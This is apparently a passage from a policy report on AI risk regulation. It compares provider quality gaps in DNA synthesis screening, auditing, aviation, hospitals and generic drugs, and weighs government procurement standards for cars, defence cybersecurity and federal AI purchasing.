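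If an attack needed both an agent and an academic tool, removing either would prevent it, so it would make little sense to ask which contributed more of the risk. Frontier rules could help by making the agent's developer refuse or monitor such work. By Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, this protection would weaken after about four months, when an open-weight agent of similar ability became available. Frontier rules would not affect an expert who can run the tool without an agent. If even a few such experts are willing to cause a disaster and the tools substantially help them, the claim that catastrophic risk comes only from the largest developers is wrong. Nobody has good evidence on how many of these experts are willing to cause a disaster or how much the tools would help them.

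### Medical value and managed access

Restricting the tools would hinder medical research. Scientists used protein models during the Covid-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to Chan and colleagues. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a biological model that suggested a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which may lead to new therapies. The same capability is often both useful and dangerous. For example, several of the index's Red tools can help predict which mutations would let a pathogen escape immunity, which vaccine designers also need to predict.

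NTI proposes managed access as a compromise. Developers would sort tools by risk, leave the low-risk ones open and check that users of the others have a legitimate purpose. Half of the 57 tools in the index needed no immediate action, so they could stay open. The main difficulty is that a university group may have lost its funding and its students a year after publishing a tool, whereas a frontier company can pay staff to vet customers and watch for abuse. A shared service that vetted users for many laboratories would be cheaper, though it couldn't retrieve the eight Red tools that are already fully open.

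### Screening DNA orders

Turning a digital design into a living thing usually requires synthetic DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. Those companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying, whichever AI tool the customer used. The strongest argument against regulating the models themselves is that this screening can work even when a model is open and its developer no longer works on it.

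Until recently, screening orders for synthetic DNA was mostly voluntary in the United States. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties, and the policy will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software checked by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that the screening software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

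The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve federal grantees may screen all their customers, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes criticisms from two researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

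AI tools can also make screening harder. Screening software has mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Microsoft researchers showed that AI-designed variants could get past it. They disclosed the weakness privately, and updated software caught many more of the variants. Chan and colleagues report a later test of four screening systems. Some of the updated systems worked, but the testers warned that better design tools would soon require stronger screening. Chan and colleagues also recommend that suppliers share information, because one supplier can't see what a customer has ordered from another. Customer checks offer little protection against an insider at a respectable laboratory.

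A malicious buyer can look for the supplier with the worst screening, so that supplier matters more than the average. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers and that 90% catch dangerous orders in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both goals, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen fully. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are weak. That secrecy would make it harder for honest buyers to avoid weak suppliers, so requiring every supplier to screen would be better.

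Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could become the basis for such a requirement. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to American or foreign customers, and to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Major American suppliers support a rule for the whole market, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American conditions for market access could spread screening further without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to keep their American customers. These conditions would not put pressure on suppliers that sell nothing in the United States.

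## Quality differences in auditing, aviation, hospitals and generic drugs

Researchers have tested few AI providers, and their estimates of k, the relative failure rate, vary a lot depending on which products they compare. Older industries have better data. American authorities have inspected company auditors, investigated air accidents and collected data on hospital deaths for many years, and researchers have compared generic drugs from different factories. These records show how much providers can differ even when they all need a licence or approval, and where the resulting harm falls.

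### Auditors of public companies

Investors rely on outside auditors to check companies' accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors review some of a firm's audits and record a serious deficiency when the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence.

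Results for the six largest firms come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* and Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms* cover the others, for which the latest figures are from 2024:

| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
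|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Eight independent firms inspected every year | No figure | 52% | No figure |
| Small firms in global networks | 35% | 26% | No figure |
| Small independent firms | 67% | 61% | No figure |

Small independent audit firms failed three times as often as the Big Four in 2024. Small firms that belonged to a global network did almost as well as the Big Four, so size alone explains little of the gap. The networks probably help by giving their small members the same methods and training.

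Between 2023 and 2025, the gap in audit quality between the Big Four and the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio. In 2023, BDO and Grant Thornton together had deficiencies in 70% of inspected audits, 44 percentage points more than the Big Four and 2.7 times their rate. In 2025 the difference was 26 points, but the two firms' deficiency rate was 4.3 times that of the Big Four. Both groups improved, but the Big Four improved proportionally faster. The ratio determines each group's share of the harm, while the difference in points measures how much better off a client would be with a Big Four auditor.

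The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value. If harm is proportional to that value, the formula in the first section implies that other auditors cause most of the harm only if they fail more than four times as often as the Big Four. Even if all the other auditors had failed at the small independent firms' 2024 rate of 61%, they would have caused about 43% of the harm. At BDO's and Grant Thornton's combined 2025 rate, their share would be 52%.

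The main confounder is that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, and the risky audits at a small firm may differ from those at a large one. PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the inspected audits are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable among firms. A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The centre represents auditors, but it is right that the rates measure how well firms checked the accounts, which is only loosely related to what investors lost.

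### Airlines and private flying

Aviation is the closest parallel to frontier AI law, because its strictest rules apply where one failure can kill many people. By the definitions in NTSB's *Statistical Reviews*, American airline rules cover planes with more than nine passenger seats and large cargo planes. Commuter and charter flights in smaller aircraft have their own rules. General aviation is the rest of civil flying, including private trips, flying lessons and crop-dusting, most of it under lighter rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in all three groups, and NTSB's *Aviation* data page gives these totals for 2018:

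| Type of flying | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Commuter and charter | 42 | 7 | 16 |
| General aviation | 1,275 | 224 | 379 |

General aviation accounted for 96% of the deaths. The pattern was similar in 2024, when the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* counted 321 deaths, 300 of them aboard general aviation aircraft and none on scheduled airlines. In the European Union, non-commercial flights accounted for 91.2% of that year's 91 deaths, according to AVweb's *EU Air Accident Fatalities Declined in 2024*.

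The Federal Aviation Administration's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a rate of 0.89 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation in fiscal 2018. The airlines flew about 17.6 million hours in 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. If they flew about as much in 2018, their single fatal accident comes to 0.006 per 100,000 hours, and general aviation's rate was about 150 times as high. Because the airline rate is based on one accident, the true ratio could be below 30 or far above 150.

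General aviation flies more hours than the airlines do. The FAA's estimates for 2024 imply about 29 million hours for general aviation. But its aircraft carry few people, while airline passengers made 764 million boardings in 2014, so the safety gap is even wider per traveller than per flight hour.

A single airline disaster can still change a year's death total. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed all 67 people on both aircraft. General aviation deaths totaled 2,908 over the eight years to 2024, according to the FAA's yearly figures, or about 364 a year, more than five times the number killed in that collision.

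The main confounder is that airlines and general aviation do different kinds of flying. Two-thirds of the general aviation aircraft that had accidents in 2018 were on personal flights, which often use small planes with one pilot. An airliner has two professional pilots, at least two engines and a maintenance department. Much of the gap would remain even if both groups followed the same rules, so we can't attribute all of it to regulation.

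Airlines kill so few people partly because regulators are strict with them, so the death counts do not show that the strictest rules are in the wrong place. Likewise, if frontier AI developers caused little harm under strict rules, that would not prove the rules unnecessary. But the aviation figures do show that even when rules for the most dangerous operators work very well, nearly all the remaining deaths can occur among other operators.

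The parallel with aviation is weaker in two respects. First, all but five of the 321 people who died in 2024 were on board, and many private pilots chose the risk themselves. That helps to justify lighter rules for private pilots, but not for a nudify app, whose victims never consented. Second, an airliner can kill only the people aboard and near it, whereas nobody knows how many people an AI catastrophe could kill, so past deaths are a much better guide to future risk in aviation than in AI.

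### Hospitals

In hospitals, unlike aviation, researchers can compare providers that do the same work. *Health Care Exceptionalism* (Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2016) measured 30-day survival rates for heart-attack patients at 2,890 hospitals, adjusted for the patients' age, health and other characteristics. The patients were aged 66 and over and insured by Medicare, the US public programme for older people.

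Average 30-day survival was 82%, and the standard deviation between hospitals was 3 percentage points. At a hospital one standard deviation below average, about 21% of patients would die within 30 days, 1.4 times the 15% of comparable patients who would die at a hospital one standard deviation above. For heart failure and pneumonia, the standard deviation was 2 points.

The main confounder is that some hospitals treat sicker patients, and medical records may not capture all of the difference. This is less worrying because the study's main results changed only slightly with a much cruder adjustment or none at all. Other researchers also supported the adjustment for heart attacks by comparing similar patients whom ambulance districts sent to different hospitals.

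Chandra and colleagues found that a hospital with heart-attack survival one percentage point higher had 17% more heart-attack patients than others in its area, and its patient numbers grew 1.5 percentage points faster over the next two years. Large hospitals may be better partly because they get more practice. But the link between quality and size was stronger for patients who transferred from another hospital than for those who arrived through the emergency room. This suggests that patients or their doctors also choose better hospitals, although economists often assume that patients can't tell good hospitals from bad ones.

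Heart-attack survival rose by 3.9 percentage points between 1996 and 2008. A shift of patients to better hospitals, including new ones, accounted for 23% of the rise, and improvement within hospitals accounted for the rest. The shift accounted for 18% of a much smaller gain in heart-failure survival and 6% of the gain for pneumonia.

Patient satisfaction was a poor guide to the quality of care. Hospitals that scored well on patient surveys, which asked about things like quiet rooms and how well nurses communicated, tended to have fewer patients and slightly lower survival. User ratings of an app may be no better as evidence of safety, especially for a companion chatbot that people like because it agrees with them.

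### Correcting for small numbers

Chance makes small providers look more different from each other than they are. The study included hospitals with as few as 25 heart-attack patients over three years. If every hospital of that size had a true survival rate of 82%, their observed rates would vary by chance alone, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, more than twice the real spread between hospitals. Small hospitals would therefore fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking.

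Statisticians correct for this by pulling each result towards the average, and they pull hardest on the results with the fewest cases behind them. This is called shrinkage:

adjusted rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here τ is the true standard deviation between providers, p is the average rate and n is the provider's number of cases. The term p(1 − p)/n is the variance due to chance. Researchers estimate τ² by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance.

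Take two invented hospitals where 72% of patients survived, with the study's average of 82% and its τ of 3 points:

| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 900 |
| Survivors | 18 | 648 |
| Observed survival | 72% | 72% |
| Weight on its own result (w) | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Adjusted survival | 80.7% | 73.5% |

The small hospital and the large one both look ten points below average in the raw data. After the correction, the small hospital is only 1.3 points below average, because two or three unlucky cases could explain its result. The large one is still 8.5 points below and deserves an investigation.

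The same problem affects tests of AI products. In Brewster's study of teenagers in crisis, 15 companion chatbots had three conversations each and missed the need for further care 60% of the time. Even if all 15 were equally good, we would expect about three to fail every conversation and one to pass every one. A parent who used those results to choose a chatbot would mostly be choosing at random.

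Shrinkage doesn't explain away a gap between whole groups, though. The 61% rate for small independent auditors combines inspections at many firms, so it doesn't depend on the luck of any one of them. An assessor should pull a small independent firm's rate towards that 61%. Pulling it towards 39%, the 2024 average for all inspected audit firms, would make the firm look better than its own group's record justifies. When a provider has hardly any data, its adjusted score will be close to average whatever its true quality, so an assessor should not treat that score as proof of safety.

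### Generic drugs from different factories

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug whose patent protection has ended, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve it as equivalent. Factories can still differ in how carefully they make it. According to a release from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, a study led by In Joon Noh was the first to trace a large sample of generics to the factories that made them. The FDA treats the factory behind each drug as confidential, so the researchers extracted this information from a database of drug labels.

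A study compared 2,443 generic drugs sold in the United States between 2009 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025). Of these, 1,284 came from emerging economies, mainly India, and 1,159 from advanced ones, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. The researchers matched drugs that had the same active ingredient and form (such as a tablet) and were taken the same way. They counted reports to the FDA of serious harm, including hospitalisation, disability and death. Indian-made drugs had 54% more such reports than their American-made equivalents after adjustment for sales and other factors. Older drugs, whose makers compete hardest on price, accounted for the difference.

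The main confounder is reporting. The Indian industry's lobby group, cited by ThePrint, objected that the FDA's database has reporting biases, doesn't record how many people took each drug and can't prove what caused an illness. The study's adjustment for sales partly answers the second objection. On the first, *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) argues that random errors in the reports would hide a difference between countries rather than create one. But the errors would not be random if doctors were quicker to report a problem when they knew that a drug came from India. Few doctors do know, since labels need not name the country, so this bias is probably small. The study's result is also an average, and John Gray, who co-wrote the study with Ball, stressed that India has good manufacturers and America has bad ones.

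Put side by side, the four industries give very different values of k:

| Comparison | k | Share of activity at which the weaker group causes most failures | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small independent auditors and the Big Four, 2024 | 3.1 | 25% | How inspectors choose audits |
| General aviation and airlines, fatal accidents per hour, 2018 | About 150 | Under 1% | Different aircraft, pilots and purposes |
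| Hospitals one standard deviation below and above average | 1.4 | 42% | Sicker patients |
| Indian and American generics | 1.5 | 39% | Uneven reporting |

The two lowest values come from comparing providers that treat the same illness or sell the same drug, while the very large value for aviation comes from comparing different activities. If AI is similar, k may be modest among hosts that serve the same model to similar customers and much larger among products with different purposes, such as companions and general assistants. But licensing and approval keep the worst hospitals and drug factories off the market. AI hosts and app makers face no such entry test in most places, so their k could be higher than these industries suggest.

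### What narrowed the gaps

Auditing improved greatly after repeated inspections with published results. BDO's deficiency rate fell by more than half in two years. The Big Four's latest results are harder to interpret. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post estimates the probability of such a fall by chance at one in 6,000. On the earlier trend, the combined Big Four rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025, but it was 8%.

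The post suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB publicly explained the previous year's improvement but not this one, and it dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms contested the findings. The post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. The number of restated accounts would be an independent check on the inspectors' grades, because inspectors don't control it, but one restatement in 312 audits is too few to show a change over a single year.

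General aviation has become safer with few new mandatory rules. Its fatal accident rate fell from 0.95 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2019 to an estimated 0.68 in 2024. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), from a joint committee of the FAA and industry, estimates 0.52 for fiscal 2026 up to late August. The committee has developed 46 voluntary safety measures for pilots and owners. The FAA also installs cameras that show pilots the weather along their route, and credits them with cutting weather-related accidents in Alaska by 85% between 2007 and 2014. Better forecasts and equipment may have contributed to the drop in Alaska. Still, free tools can reach people whom inspectors rarely visit, much as a safer default setting in Ollama would reach the owners of exposed servers.

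Drug factories find it harder to hide problems when inspectors arrive unannounced. The FDA traditionally gave American factories little or no notice but told foreign ones weeks or months ahead, partly because inspectors needed visas. During a recent pilot programme, it inspected some Indian factories unannounced. In a working paper that Ball described to the Senate, the odds of the worst inspection result were nearly 250% higher at these visits than at earlier announced inspections of the same factories. A factory with a 10% chance of the worst result at an announced inspection would therefore have a chance of about 28% at an unannounced one.

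Ball also wants drug labels to carry a five-star quality rating, like the ones for car safety. In an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, people preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. The choices were hypothetical, and a real rating would work only if patients could get the better version at their pharmacy.

The best-known evidence for public grades comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade in the window. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by an estimated 20%. The study became a standard argument for disclosure.

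Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and concluded that the evidence did not support crediting the grades with the fall in illness. In the years before the grades, Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. When it ended, hospital admissions dropped across the region, so the same statistical method also found an "effect" in counties that had not changed their grading. A few outbreaks also cause most of the admissions, so in a short study the end of one can easily look like the effect of a policy. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improved methods could have missed even a substantial benefit, so the grades may have prevented some illness.

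Jin and Leslie's reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), reported that the fall was still clear when Los Angeles was compared with central and northern California, but insignificant against the rest of Southern California. The grades could explain both results only if they had also reduced illness in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) raised that implication in the title of their response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

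The dispute is about illness. Inspection scores also rose, but higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An inspector who knows that a B could ruin a restaurant may be reluctant to give one. Public grades for AI products would put the same pressure on assessors, particularly if the developers paid them.

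### What carries over to AI

The drug study applies most directly to open-weight models. FDA approval covers a drug's design and permits a factory to make it, but the care taken with each batch can still vary. A safety test of GLM-5.2 likewise covers one copy of the model, and each host can then change its precision, template or filters. In both markets, buyers can see price more easily than quality, which rewards suppliers for cutting costs in ways nobody will notice, so unannounced tests make sense in both.

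Aviation has a nearly complete record of accidents and flying time, and AI has no equivalent. The NTSB must by law investigate every civil air accident, and the FAA surveys aircraft owners about their flight hours. Both cover amateur pilots, who are lightly regulated. AI incident databases depend on press reports, and nobody has comparable figures for how much AI systems are used. A government could start to fill this gap by investigating serious incidents and surveying hosts and app makers about their traffic, without first deciding whether to license anyone.

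Other features of these industries don't apply to AI. A good hospital needs new buildings and nurses before it can treat many more patients, which is one reason why patients' movement added only about a point to survival in 12 years. Software copies at almost no cost, so a better model or filter can reach millions of users within days, and competition could improve safety much faster than it did in hospitals. It could also reduce safety just as fast if a cheaper but less safe model attracts the customers. Some AI users also look for the product that refuses least. Patients don't seek out unsafe hospitals, although a dishonest company might well look for a lax auditor.

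Failures can also be correlated, meaning that the same fault affects many users together. A surgeon's mistake usually harms one patient. If an update makes a chatbot miss hints of suicide, it may fail every user who gives such hints until the developer notices. This also makes tests less informative than they look. The shrinkage formula above assumes independent cases. If any two conversations in a test have a correlation of ρ because they share a software version, n conversations carry only as much information about the provider's long-run quality as this many independent ones:

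n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.05, 900 conversations provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. In the hospital example, the weight on the large provider's own result would fall from 0.85 to 0.11. An assessor would learn more from a few conversations after each update than from 900 in one week.

Aviation has correlated faults too, since a flaw in a design or on a production line can affect many aircraft. In January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, which it could do because it knew who operated each one. The developer of a closed model can similarly withdraw a faulty version from all its users at once.

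Auditors of public companies register with the PCAOB, and even the owner of a small private plane normally has to register it, but a person who downloads an open-weight model does not register with anyone. An authority therefore has no list of copies to order out of use, no premises to inspect and no licence to revoke. It could require commercial hosts and app makers to register, accept inspections and hold licences, and they are easier to find because they need customers. These rules would not cover someone who runs a private copy to commit fraud.

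## Procurement standards, from government cars to government AI

A government can also raise safety by setting standards for what it buys, without licensing anyone. The United States did this for cars in the 1960s, shortly before it regulated all new cars, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

### From government cars to every car

On August 30, 1964, the U.S. Congress passed a law requiring the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, to set safety standards for the passenger vehicles the government bought. GSA had a year to publish them. The standards would take effect a year and 90 days after publication, which gave manufacturers time to prepare. The law exempted vehicles for combat and military training.

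The first standards, GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), came out on June 30, 1965, and took effect on September 28, 1966. By then Congress had gone further with the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, dated September 9, which required safety standards for every new car. The Act ordered the Secretary of Commerce to issue the first ones by January 31, 1967, "based upon existing safety standards". The government published the rule on steering columns in February 1967, and the first group of standards applied from January 1, 1968.

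Most of those mandatory standards came from GSA's purchasing standards. Bunch and Kubacki (1978), in *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements*, a study for the Department of Transportation, list 22 original standards for passenger cars and trace 16 to GSA, one jointly with the Society of Automotive Engineers. Officials rewrote GSA's standard for steering columns because Congress had left them so little time. The purchasing rule therefore gave regulators a text that manufacturers already knew.

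Much of the technology was older than either law. Manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing energy-absorbing steering columns, and General Motors was already fitting them to all its cars when regulators considered the mandatory standard. Regulators also drew on a list, supplied by the manufacturers, of standards the companies could meet with existing technology. The industry supported every original standard except one on wheel nuts, which it considered frivolous.

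### What changed before and after the mandate

The purchasing rule's effect is hard to isolate, because GSA's standards took effect 19 days after the date of the law that would replace them. GSA's fuel-system standard applied alone for less than three months, from October 1967 until a mandatory standard replaced it on January 1, 1968, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

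Manufacturers upgraded cars for the public before they had to. General Motors made six features standard on all its 1966 models, including rear seat belts and padded dashboards, and Time's *Autos* attributed the decision to pressure from Congress. Chrysler, Ford and American Motors also made rear belts standard. But Lewis (1965) reported in *Automotive Fleet* that the belts would add $15 to $23 to the price and that buyers could have them left out. Nearly all 1967 models had dual brakes and collapsible steering columns, according to Time. These were the first models that GSA's standards covered, so the timing is consistent with manufacturers preferring to improve every car rather than build a special version for the government. But by then they also knew that a mandatory law was coming.

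The government was not an especially powerful customer. Walberg (1968) reported that the law capped the price of a new government sedan at $1,500 and that GSA was considering compact cars, partly because it received too few bids.

The mandatory law covered manufacturers whether or not they sold to the government. It banned the manufacture, sale or import of new cars that didn't meet the standards. Civil penalties ran up to $1,000 per violation and $400,000 for a related series of violations. Manufacturers had to certify their own cars and could not knowingly issue false certificates.

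*Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards*, a 1976 report by Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), used crash records from North Carolina and New York to compare newer cars with those from before 1966. Deaths and serious injuries were 15% to 25% lower in cars from the 1966 to 1968 model years and 25% to 30% lower in those from 1969 and 1970. Cars from 1971 to 1973 were little or no safer than the 1969 and 1970 models. The 1966 models came out before even GSA's standards took effect, so the first improvement can't all be due to federal rules. About 30 states had also begun requiring front seat belts.

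GAO estimated that safety improvements to cars up to the 1970 models had saved about 28,230 lives by 1974, at a cost of about $7.2 billion. It had to assume that North Carolina was typical of the country. The estimate of lives saved also includes those saved by features that manufacturers fitted before the mandatory standards took effect.

Later federal estimates are much larger. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a study for NHTSA, estimated that 613,501 lives were saved from 1960 to 2012. This total also includes lives saved by features that were fitted before a standard required them, or that no standard required. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane 2024) separated out voluntary improvements and attributed 63% of the benefits from 1968 to 2019, measured in dollars, to the federal standards. Applying that share to the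 613,501 lives gives about 386,000 saved by the standards. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies cover different years and the dollar figure includes prevented injuries and vehicle damage.

The mandate took a long time to have its full effect. In 1975, the risk of death in the average vehicle on the road was still more than 90% of its 1955 level, because many older cars remained in use. The only abrupt improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws led millions of people to wear the seat belts their cars already had. Like a seat belt that goes unworn, an AI filter does little if its host switches it off.

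*Unwarranted Delays by the Department of Transportation To Improve Light Truck Safety* (1978) reported that passenger cars had become noticeably safer since 1967 but light trucks had not, perhaps partly because some safety standards exempted them.

The 1966 Act still let governments demand more than the mandatory minimum from the vehicles they bought, but GSA seems to have stopped doing so. In *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970), NTSB recommended that GSA "again undertake" advanced standards, with grades and labels, and that the Department of Transportation learn from the government's cars before setting higher standards for everyone. Governments could likewise use AI contracts to try out a test on a few suppliers before a regulator requires it of all of them.

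### When a supplier upgrades every product

The effect on the public depends on whether a supplier improves everything it sells or only the government's version. Suppose it sells Q units a year, a share g of them to the government. A safety feature adds v to the cost of each unit, other customers will pay w extra for it, and a separate government version would cost D a year. Improving every unit is cheaper when

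(v − w)(1 − g)Q < D

A hypothetical manufacturer sells a million cars a year, 1% of them to the government. Adding a $20 feature that other buyers won't pay for would cost it $19.8 million a year on the other 990,000 cars, so it would upgrade all of them only if a separate government version cost more than that. If other buyers would pay $15 for the feature, that threshold would fall to $4.95 million. Bunch and Kubacki found that carmakers generally believed the public would not pay for safety.

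The share g also affects whether the supplier bids. A company that gets 1% of its revenue from the government may give up the contract if the requirement is expensive, while one that gets half will probably comply.

AI differs from cars in ways that make spillovers to the public less likely. Although v is small because another copy of a filter costs almost nothing, w can be negative because some customers dislike refusals and will leave. D is also small, since a company can switch a filter on for one customer's account. AI companies already sell separate government versions. Anthropic said in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models refuse less often when they work with classified material.

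A supplier has more reason to change its public product when a requirement concerns training. If it had to leave hacking material out of a model's training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would need a second training run to keep an unfiltered version for everyone else. Buyers who want to influence the public product should therefore ask for changes to the shared model, although these are the most expensive changes and the hardest for a buyer to check.

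### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

Checking compliance is difficult even for a very large buyer. Since 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow cybersecurity controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For eight years the Pentagon relied mostly on the contractors' own reports of compliance. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes a 2022 review by the Pentagon's inspector general that found all ten research contractors it examined in violation. Ten contractors are too few to estimate the industry's failure rate, but the result shows how easily contractors can accept a requirement without meeting it.

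The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Outside assessors would examine a contractor's records, interview its staff and test some of its security measures, usually every three years. Self-assessments began in November 2025. A second phase would have required outside assessments for many contractors from November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the Pentagon kept the self-assessments. Some government spot checks also continue.

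Cost was the main reason, but the published estimates measure different things. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) gives the highest:

| Estimate for a small firm | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's fee (Pentagon) | About $31,000 | The outside assessment alone |
| Certification (Pentagon) | About $102,000 | The fee plus preparation, documents and staff time |
| Total with self-assessment (SBA) | Up to about $388,600 | Meeting the controls and assessing itself |
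| Total with outside assessment (SBA) | Up to about $593,800 | Meeting the controls and passing an outside assessment |

The assessor's fee is about 5% of SBA's highest figure. A firm without an outside assessment could still pay almost two-thirds of that figure, so most of the expense comes from the security requirements. CSIS points out that contractors handling this information should have met those requirements years ago. Critics are therefore including in the cost of certification some work that firms had wrongly reported as done.

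Assessors were also scarce. The SBA counted more than 120,000 small businesses that would have had to comply under the second phase. In late 2025 there were 633 certified assessors, working for 92 approved organisations. If all those businesses had needed an outside assessment, each assessor would have had about 190 to do, or more than one a week over a three-year cycle. The real load would have been lower because many firms could have assessed themselves. But large contractors were adding to the load by demanding the stricter certification from subcontractors that didn't yet handle sensitive information.

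In March, GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) urged the Pentagon to address outside factors that could impede the programme. These included the shortage of assessors and the possibility that smaller contractors would leave the defence market, according to Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research predicted many such departures. Because the requirement never took effect, nobody can say how many firms would have left, and there is no evidence on whether it would have prevented data thefts.

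A company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can bid, while an established contractor already has both. A certificate for AI suppliers could likewise favour frontier developers over small competitors, even those whose products were just as safe. CSIS suggests loans and grants for small firms, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have programmes that can help pay for certification. By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

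Some checks on AI should be much cheaper, because a buyer can send test prompts to a chatbot without visiting the supplier or interviewing its staff. The audits of hosts described earlier were cheap, though a safety test would also need experts to write the prompts and judge the replies. Requirements for data security or incident response would still need the kind of inspection that CMMC struggled to provide.

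### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Federal agencies in the United States buy AI under memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Other rules come from GSA and from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. Most of these rules concern something other than how often a product causes harm:

| Rule or guidance | Main concern | Is there a common safety test with a pass mark? |
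|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21, April 2025 | Agencies' use of high-impact AI | No, but agencies must test each such system |
| OMB M-25-22, April 2025 | Data, ownership and dependence on one supplier | No |
| OMB M-26-04, December 2025 | Accuracy and political neutrality | No |
| GSA draft clause, March 2026 | Origin, data, neutrality and freedom of use | No |
| FedRAMP | Security of the cloud service | Only for security controls |
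| Bans on DeepSeek | Origin and data | No |
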